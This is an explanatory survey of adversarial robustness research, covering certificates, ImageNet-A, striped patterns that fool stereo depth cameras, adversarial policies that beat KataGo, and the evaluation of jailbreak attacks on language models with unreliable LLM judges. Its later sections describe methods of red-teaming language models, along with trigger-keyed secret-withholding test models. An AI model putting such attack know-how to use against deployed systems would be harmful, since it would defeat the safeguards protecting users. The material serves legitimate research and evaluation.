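*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, includes a theorem by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in which high accuracy makes a classifier vulnerable no matter how much data it has. The theorem uses a toy model in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly more likely to have the label's sign than the opposite sign.

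Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03 times the label, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

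To do better than 95% on ordinary inputs, a classifier must follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can make them contradict it. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ, the robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't have a robust accuracy above 19%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues reply that this conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Tsipras and colleagues compare the prediction on the altered input with the label of the original input. But the attack makes the 10,000 weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so the other label may be the better answer. The conflict disappears if small changes never alter the true label and a classifier can learn the true rule, because that rule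 is both accurate and robust.

Small changes seem to preserve the class of most photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by about 0.21 in L-infinity. Neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 around two images can overlap only if the images are within 0.063 of each other, so some function could label all the training images correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. Adversarially trained networks still lose clean accuracy, but this may be due to the training methods or a lack of data.

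### Overlapping classes

Classes can also be so close together that no classifier is robust on both. Suppose class A covers the number line evenly from 0 to 1, and class B covers it evenly from 1 to 2. A threshold at 1 makes no errors. With a budget of 0.1, however, an attacker can move both 0.95 and 1.15 to 1.05, and no classifier can give 1.05 both labels. Every point of A between 0.8 and 1 has a partner in B exactly 0.2 higher, and the classifier must fail on at least one of each pair. These pairs contain 20% of all inputs, so the adversarial risk is at least 10% for any classifier. (This uses the corrupted-instance definition.)

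*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) generalises this kind of argument. It relates the smallest possible adversarial risk to a transport distance between the classes, which measures how far the inputs of one class must move to match those of the other.

Some inputs are ambiguous even before anyone changes them. If 70% of the animals that could have produced a certain blurry photograph are cats and 30% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

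$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_k \Pr(y=k\,|\,x)\,\big]$$

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculate an upper limit on any classifier's certified robust accuracy by spreading each class's distribution over the perturbation budget, which increases the overlap between classes. They estimate a limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 and compare it with the best certified result of 2023, which was 62.84% at a budget of 2/255.

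The estimate is probably too low. RobustBench's top network correctly classifies 73.71% of test images under AutoAttack at a budget four times as large. Both figures could be correct only if AutoAttack missed failures on more than 6% of the images, and stronger attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks have rarely found close to that many additional failures. The estimate also requires the probability of each label for every possible image, which researchers must infer from a data set that normally gives one label per image.

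### Certificates from interval bounds

A developer can use a certificate to check whether a particular network will change its answer for a particular photograph, which general theorems can't establish. One of the simplest ways to compute a certificate is to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could have, one layer at a time.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and two hidden units:

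$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad s=h_1-h_2-0.5$$

The network outputs "positive" if the score s is above zero. Here h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. So h₁ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest score these ranges allow is 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.1. Since this is above zero, this short calculation proves that the output is the same for all of the infinitely many inputs within the budget.

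At a budget of 0.2, h₁ can fall to 1.1 and h₂ can rise to 0.9, so interval bounds give a lower bound of −0.3 on the score and can't certify the prediction. This bound is loose because the lowest h₁ requires a low x₁ and the highest h₂ requires a high x₁, so the two can't occur together. Both hidden units stay above zero within this budget, so the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.1, and the prediction can't change. Interval bounds certify this prediction for budgets below 0.125, while the true limit is 0.25.

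In a deep network, the excess width can grow with each layer until the bounds are useless. Complete verification methods, which always reach the right answer, avoid this problem but can take far too long on large networks. Certified training instead includes the bounds in the training objective, so the network learns weights that keep them narrow. This restricts what the network can learn. Zhang and Sun report that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically about half that of standard training.

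### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate without examining the inside of a network. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. This vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next has probability p_B, the vote can't change within an L2 distance of

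$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around the input, and 10% of them get the other label. An attacker wants to shift the cloud until half of the copies get that label. The required shift is shortest when the other label fills a half-space, whose edge is then 1.28 standard deviations from the input. The formula uses this worst case, so the certificate is valid for any network.

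The drawback is that the network must recognise very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.5 per value has a length of about 28, which is 43 times the certified radius of 0.64.

The tester also has to estimate the probabilities from random trials. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 1.9. Certifying twice that radius with the same noise would take about 500 trillion copies. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

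Sutton and colleagues criticise noise-based methods because the number of random samples needed to find even one error can grow exponentially with the dimension. This is a good objection to using noise to check whether the original network has errors nearby, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate, which concerns the smoothed classifier and doesn't depend on finding an error.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

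Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right with a certificate for the whole budget. Some robust predictions may lack a certificate, and an attack may miss some failures, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten images correctly, an attack finds adversarial examples for three of those nine, and a verifier certifies five others as robust. The robust accuracy on the ten images is either 50% or 60%, depending on the one undecided image. A better attack or verifier could settle it.

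The two limits are only 0.4 percentage points apart on the 10,000 test images for the RobustBench network with a certified accuracy of 32.24%. For new images from the same distribution, sampling error adds about 0.9 percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between the limits. RobustBench gives no certified figure for the 73.71% network, so only the upper limit is known.

Certified accuracy has improved slowly. According to Zhang and Sun, the best result on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, both at the small budget of 2/255. Smoothing also works on larger images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5. That budget is very small for images of this size. Spread evenly over an image's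 150,528 values, it changes each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

### What certificates leave out

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. An L2 certificate of 0.5 gives no guarantee if someone rotates the photograph or puts a sticker on the object, since either can change the pixel values by much more than that. Pal and colleagues show that the shape of the guaranteed region also matters. They built a classifier for data near several flat, low-dimensional surfaces and compared it with randomised smoothing on MNIST digits. Each method certified some changes that the other couldn't.

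A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so measuring it requires labels. Once the model is in use, a developer can certify its prediction for each new photograph without knowing whether the prediction is correct.

If the budget is too large, a certificate can guarantee an error. Suppose the true label is positive for numbers above 0 and negative for numbers below 0, and a certificate guarantees that a classifier predicts "positive" everywhere within a budget of 0.1 around 0.05. The classifier then also predicts "positive" at −0.05, where the true label is negative.

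## Failures in natural images, physical objects and the game of Go

Most attacks and certificates concern small changes to a test image, but someone attacking a real system has little reason to keep the changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* after surveying more than fifty papers on defences, many of which presented small changes as a security threat. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change nobody could notice, and found none.

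### What attackers need

The attackers they did find have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copyrighted video. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen may be enough, and viewers won't mind the change. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything.

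Researchers often justify work on small changes to inputs with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because of a few subtle marks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, without any knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs.

The usual distances also exclude many changes that people hardly notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel usually counts as a large change in both L2 and L-infinity. To show how much a budget can leave out, the team took a handwritten-digit network by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken at its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the digit's strokes, but by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to zero, although people could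 still read the digits. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

People with no expertise find failures too. Not Hotdog is a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog. Its users amused themselves by posting pictures that fooled it, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

### The case for studying small changes

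Goodfellow co-wrote the criticism but disagrees with part of it in the same paper. His co-authors argue that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary inputs should make a system less secure, because it gives attackers more failures to choose from. Goodfellow replies that the number of failures matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and reuse it against other models. FGSM, for example, produces only one altered version of each image. These altered images make up an extremely small part of the input space, but almost all of them fool an undefended model.

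Another reply is that a network should at least handle small changes correctly. A 3 with slightly greyer pixels is still a 3, so a network that classifies it as an 8 hasn't learned the intended concept, whether or not an attacker would make that change.

This is a good reason to care when a model fails the test, but passing it shows much less. The digit network passed at a budget of 0.3 and still failed completely when the background changed. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated small changes as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the best solutions so far don't seem to carry over, because they train directly on the measure that the test uses.

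They recommend that researchers who want to improve security start from a real system and a realistic attacker. A tester could, for example, hold back whole families of changes during training, then test the model on them. The best defence may also lie outside the model. A voice assistant that announces every command it receives makes hidden commands harder to exploit, even if its speech recognition is no better.

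### Photographs that a model misread

Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example includes unaltered inputs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those easily confused with each other, so that most mistakes would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

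The researchers downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had already labelled. Two versions of the ResNet-50 network then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network classified even one crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80.

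Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of these classes right. DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the selection, got about 2% of ImageNet-A right. The students' own accuracy was about 90%, by the researchers' estimate. Other networks also did badly:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
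| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Adversarial training, the most reliable defence against small changes, didn't help here. Training a ResNet-50 on 80% of the collection didn't help either, and its accuracy on the other 20% was still below 2%.

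Among later models, OpenAI's CLIP scored about 77% in 2021, and Google's CoCa scored about 90% in 2022, roughly the same as the students. Both trained on enormous collections of web images, which may have included some of the test photographs.

The photographs also give clues to what networks rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the networks tended to predict "hummingbird" when a photograph showed a hummingbird feeder, and "shovel" when it showed snow. In a series of pictures of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A search over pixel values rarely gives clues that are this easy to interpret, because the change it finds usually looks like noise.

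### The selection effect

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so it isn't a fair test for comparing ResNet-50 with other networks. Suppose three models each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, and a researcher builds a test set from the 1,000 that the first model got wrong. The second model also misclassifies 900 of those photographs, and the third misclassifies 300. On the new test set, the first model scores 0%, the second 10% and the third 70%, although all three are equally accurate on the original photographs.

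A higher score on ImageNet-A may therefore mean that a model makes fewer errors, or only that its errors differ from ResNet-50's. Such a difference may account for part of DeiT-base's lead, since its design is very different from ResNet-50's. CoCa's 90% shows that it avoids most of ResNet-50's mistakes, but gives little indication of how many it makes of its own. Finding those would require repeating the selection with CoCa as the filter.

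The very low early scores are more informative. If DenseNet-121's errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have scored close to its usual 90%. It scored 2%, which shows that the two networks share many weaknesses. However, the selection also favoured photographs on which ResNet-50 was badly wrong, and these are probably harder than average for any model.

### Patterns that mislead depth cameras

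An altered image file shows only that a model fails on that file. In the street, an attacker has to change an object, and the change must still cause an error after the light, viewing angle and camera have affected the picture. Several teams have tested such changes on stereo cameras, which robots and some vehicles use to judge distance.

A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted between them, a quantity called the disparity. The distance z then follows from

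$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

where d is the disparity in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras, and f is their focal length, also in pixels. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that repetitive patterns make the matching ambiguous, because several places in one picture look the same as a single place in the other.

Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A car 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If someone paints the back of the car with stripes that repeat every 15 centimetres, the pattern repeats every 10 pixels in the picture. A program that matches a stripe to its neighbour will measure a disparity of 30 or 10 pixels and place the car at 10 or 30 metres.

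A team led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this ambiguity by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough to exploit it.

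A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. "These things can also happen naturally," Rampazzi said. The team's defences therefore address the matching itself. For conventional algorithms, the researchers wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

The university's announcement, dated 22 September, doesn't give the size of the distance errors, the range at which they occurred or the number of trials. It describes simulations and tests with a real vehicle at a controlled site, but none in ordinary traffic. It also mentions no attempt to design a new pattern that defeats the defences. The history of defences for image classifiers suggests that such an attempt should be one of the next tests.

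Earlier work shows why physical tests are necessary. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures that misled depth estimation in digital images worked poorly as physical patches. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats, forming stripes, made the patch much more effective, and the striped patch also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole object and is meant to blend it into the background. In tests with a complete driving system, such textures led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

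Even the correct distance can be uncertain in such tests. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes an experiment with a ground vehicle that had stereo cameras but no laser scanner to measure distances directly. The researchers also took their reference distances from stereo matching, using unique colours that were easy to match. This is a reasonable substitute, but a laser measurement would be stronger evidence.

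The problem also affects thermal cameras. According to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026), Rampazzi's group found that heat sources in the surroundings could make these cameras miss real obstacles or detect ones that weren't there.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs have been far better than any human for years, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they practise against an opponent that is always trying to win. These facts made it seem reasonable to hope that the programs would have no simple weaknesses.

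Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this hope on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches possible continuations before it moves. It plays better with more search steps, called "visits". The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

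The adversary that played against KataGo was another Go program. Its network started with randomly initialized weights and trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions and later stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves. While searching, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, but it had no access to that network's weights or gradients.

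The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules that KataGo used. These wins depended on a technicality, because people playing each other would normally remove the adversary's hopeless stones before counting. After the researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

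They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a real weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often realised its mistake only one move before the capture. The results depended on how much KataGo searched:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
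|---|---|---|---|
| Protected against early passing | none | 1,048 | 100% |
| Protected against early passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour to choose one move on good home hardware. The adversary played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could be between about 58% and 84%, but KataGo was still probably losing more often than it won.

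The adversary was a poor player that lost to human amateurs, yet it could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional. A Go player who can beat a champion can normally beat weaker players too. The adversary had evidently learned KataGo's particular weakness and not much else about Go.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring strategy without help from a computer. On a public Go server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people later used the strategy to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it had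 learned to predict KataGo's moves and not theirs.

The Go results avoid two problems with pixel attacks. The adversary could make only legal moves, so nobody had to choose a perturbation budget. There was also no doubt about whether the original label still applied, because the final score showed who had won.

### Defences in Go

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring strategy was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against these versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using a form of the ring strategy.

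Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in more depth. The first was Wu's training on ring positions, which by then had continued for more than twice as long. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. Perhaps a network of the usual kind couldn't follow a ring all the way round. In each case, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

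| Defended program | New adversary's strategy | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | ring | 512 | 81% |
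| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" strategy, the adversary got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat.

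The nine rounds of training made KataGo good at beating the adversaries it had already played, but the last version still lost to new forms of the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. People find these variations no harder than the original, so KataGo had apparently learned to counter particular rings without learning the general idea. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the programs learn, because a program that only plays itself may never come across the strategy.

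The defences made attacks take more computation, and more search often helped, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation needed to train a successful adversary and by how well extra search protects the program. Their third standard is that nobody should be able to make the program lose through a blunder that a person would avoid, and none of the defended programs met it. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and later training may have fixed some of these weaknesses.

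Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the results show that high average performance is not enough to make a system robust, because KataGo was vulnerable despite its very high average performance.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

The adversary was trained to beat KataGo and won 97.3% of its games against it. That rate doesn't measure how often KataGo would lose to the people who normally play it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. The ring was probably very rare in ordinary games, but no one had measured how often it occurred.

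The dragonfly photographs don't give an error rate either. The students kept 80 of 81,413, or about one in a thousand, but with more time they could have chosen hundreds more. The 8,925 photographs that passed the networks' filter may include some with wrong labels, and the filter had already removed any that a network got right on a single crop. To estimate ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies, one would have to check the labels of a random sample and count the network's mistakes.

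A carmaker would need to know how often vehicles encounter the striped patterns at a distance and angle that cause a harmful error. Driving records could provide an estimate for fences and other accidental patterns, but not for deliberate attacks, which depend on what people know and want. In Go, the ring strategy became more common once the researchers published it, so a program could start losing more often without any change to its network.

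## Measuring worst-case behaviour in language models

A game of Go ends with a score that shows who won, but somebody has to judge whether a language model's text is a failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this makes robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. Image researchers made slow progress even on precisely defined problems, such as resisting changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel. For language models, the aim is usually to prevent all "harmful" output, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

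### Definitions for text

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from a general definition of the worst case. If C(x) is the set of permitted changes to an input x, and d measures how much two outputs differ, the largest change in the output of a model f is

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

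The definitions of C(x) and d used for image classifiers don't work for text. In those definitions, C(x) contains every input within the perturbation budget, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

Counting changed words is a poor measure of how much two replies differ, because replies that share hardly any words can be equally good, and adding "not" to a reply can reverse its meaning. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token before and after a change to the input. This comparison needs no judge, but the probabilities also shift when the model merely becomes more likely to use a synonym.

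Text consists of separate tokens, so it has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. A gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Rando et al. (2025) and Schwinn et al. (2025) both reported that skilled people still found failures that automatic searches missed.

Weak searches also make it hard to tell when a test of a language model is faulty. For image classifiers, an attack that may replace the image with any other image should always succeed, so a failure means that the test is faulty. But automatic attacks on language models often fail with no limit on the input, even when the model has no special defence.

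Most researchers who test language models don't limit how much an attacker may change the input. Image attacks need a limit because if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. Instructions for making a weapon are unwanted whatever the user typed. Some researchers therefore consider the problem simpler for language models, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs. But without a limit, tests are hard to compare, and an attack can count as a success even if the user learns nothing new, as when the model repeats a dangerous text the user supplied. A model can also pass the test by refusing every request, so a robustness score should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

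### The average rewording and the worst one

Questions with known answers avoid some of these difficulties. A tester can reword a question without changing its answer and check whether the model still gets it right. The usual summary is the accuracy drop, which Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, write as

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})=y_i\big]\Big)$$

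where the second term uses an altered version of each text. They took the altered texts from an existing collection, whose makers had searched for changes that cause errors. The drop is still an average over a fixed set, and a new search against the model under test could find more failures. This affects how to read their finding that compressing a model generally made it more robust. The compressed models may really be more robust, or the stored attacks may just transfer to them less well.

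Ordinary rewording of questions usually lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 300 easy science questions fell from 90% to 84%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models also lost accuracy across six sets of questions.

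Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured the worst wording instead. They had one language model reword 500 problems from each of three collections and another discard any version whose answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. A problem counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model gets the original and every version right. It counts towards best-case accuracy if the model gets any of them right. These are four of their results on school arithmetic:

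| Model | Worst case | Original wording | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% |

The last two models are almost level on the original wording, but Qwen2.5-7B's worst-case accuracy is nearly twice as high.

A model can lose little accuracy on average but much more in the worst case. If each of 20 versions of a problem independently has a 4.4% chance of turning a right answer wrong, only about 41% of right answers stay right on all 20, which is the share that did for Phi-4. But errors in the test accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, a perfect model will be marked wrong at least once on about a third of the problems over 20 versions.

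When Thakur and colleagues changed the models that wrote, checked and judged the reworded problems, the average drop from original to worst-case accuracy shrank from 45.9 to as little as 34.0 percentage points. No person checked the models' verdicts. The most damaging kind of rewording turned a problem into a series of smaller questions. In one example, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which would be correct if the rewording had dropped one of the numbers.

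Even a flawless version of this test covers only the wordings on its list. An attacker can keep looking, so the worst-case risk is the highest failure rate that any permitted attack can achieve:

$$R^*(B)=\sup_{a\in A,\;\mathrm{cost}(a)\le B}\Pr\big[a \text{ makes the model fail}\big]$$

Here A is the set of attacks in the threat model, and B limits the attacker's effort. As with images, an average over small changes can't replace this quantity, because an attacker can pick the few changes that work.

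### When the judge is wrong

A judge of arithmetic only has to compare two answers. Deciding whether a reply is harmful is harder, and tests produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers usually give the job to another language model. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this:

- Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless.
- An input that fools the model may lead to a reply that also fools the judge.
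- A developer can build a similar judge into the defence. A defence that blocks everything the judge would flag gets a perfect score, whatever else it lets through.

Tests on images mainly err by missing failures, but a judge of a language model's output can also count acceptable text as a failure. The measured attack success rate may therefore be too high or too low.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human ratings. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods ranging from a plain request to heavy automatic search. A first judge flagged replies as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The study reports that only 1,437 of these (22%) were rated 3 or higher, the threshold for "harmful". The raters assessed whether the model complied, so their ratings don't show whether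 its instructions would work.

Four other judges then classified 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On average, they did only slightly better than a coin flip. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that one judge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, so no choice of threshold would have made it accurate. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong answer.

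These figures cover only the replies left after the first judge had removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, so they aren't the error rate for all replies. A judge that is right about 900 plain refusals and half of 100 doubtful replies is 95% accurate overall, which may explain why earlier studies found close agreement with people. But an attack's measured success rate depends on how the judge classifies the doubtful replies.

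The error grows when an attack draws many replies and counts one flagged reply as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The researchers therefore multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}$$

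An attack with a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 20% has a corrected rate of 18%, the product of the two. In one comparison, an attack that relied on sampling many replies had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

This correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. If a tester collects ten flagged replies to one request, and each independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, there is an 89% chance that at least one is harmful. The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, and this omission would make a model look safer than it is.

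When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%, which is still poor. Selecting requests this way also tends to leave out harms that are hard to recognise.

### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues would prefer not to use the judge in much of this research. A test could check only whether a model writes a slur, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular trigger, and count an attack as successful if the key appears. Because they know that a working input exists, they can be certain that a failed search missed it, whereas tests of ordinary models can't establish whether a failed search missed anything.

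They also recommend open models, shared leaderboards and access to fixed versions of commercial models, since companies often change them without notice. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are exposing a real security problem or trying to understand robustness. A vague idea of harm may be enough to expose a problem if the danger is clear, but researchers need a formal definition to make scientific comparisons.

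Gilmer and colleagues' objection to small pixel changes also applies to testing whether a model can guard a key. A model could guard its key perfectly and still fail in ways that matter more, and real products surround the model with filters and monitoring. Schwinn and colleagues concede that people studying real systems have found weaknesses that automatic attacks missed. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who can't solve well-defined problems have little hope of solving vague ones. The test seems better suited to comparing attacks than to certifying that a model is safe.

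### Risk against the attacker's computation

Researchers can limit an attacker's effort even without a perturbation budget. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a set of testing tools, recommends counting the queries and computation used to find an input separately from those used to sample replies to it.

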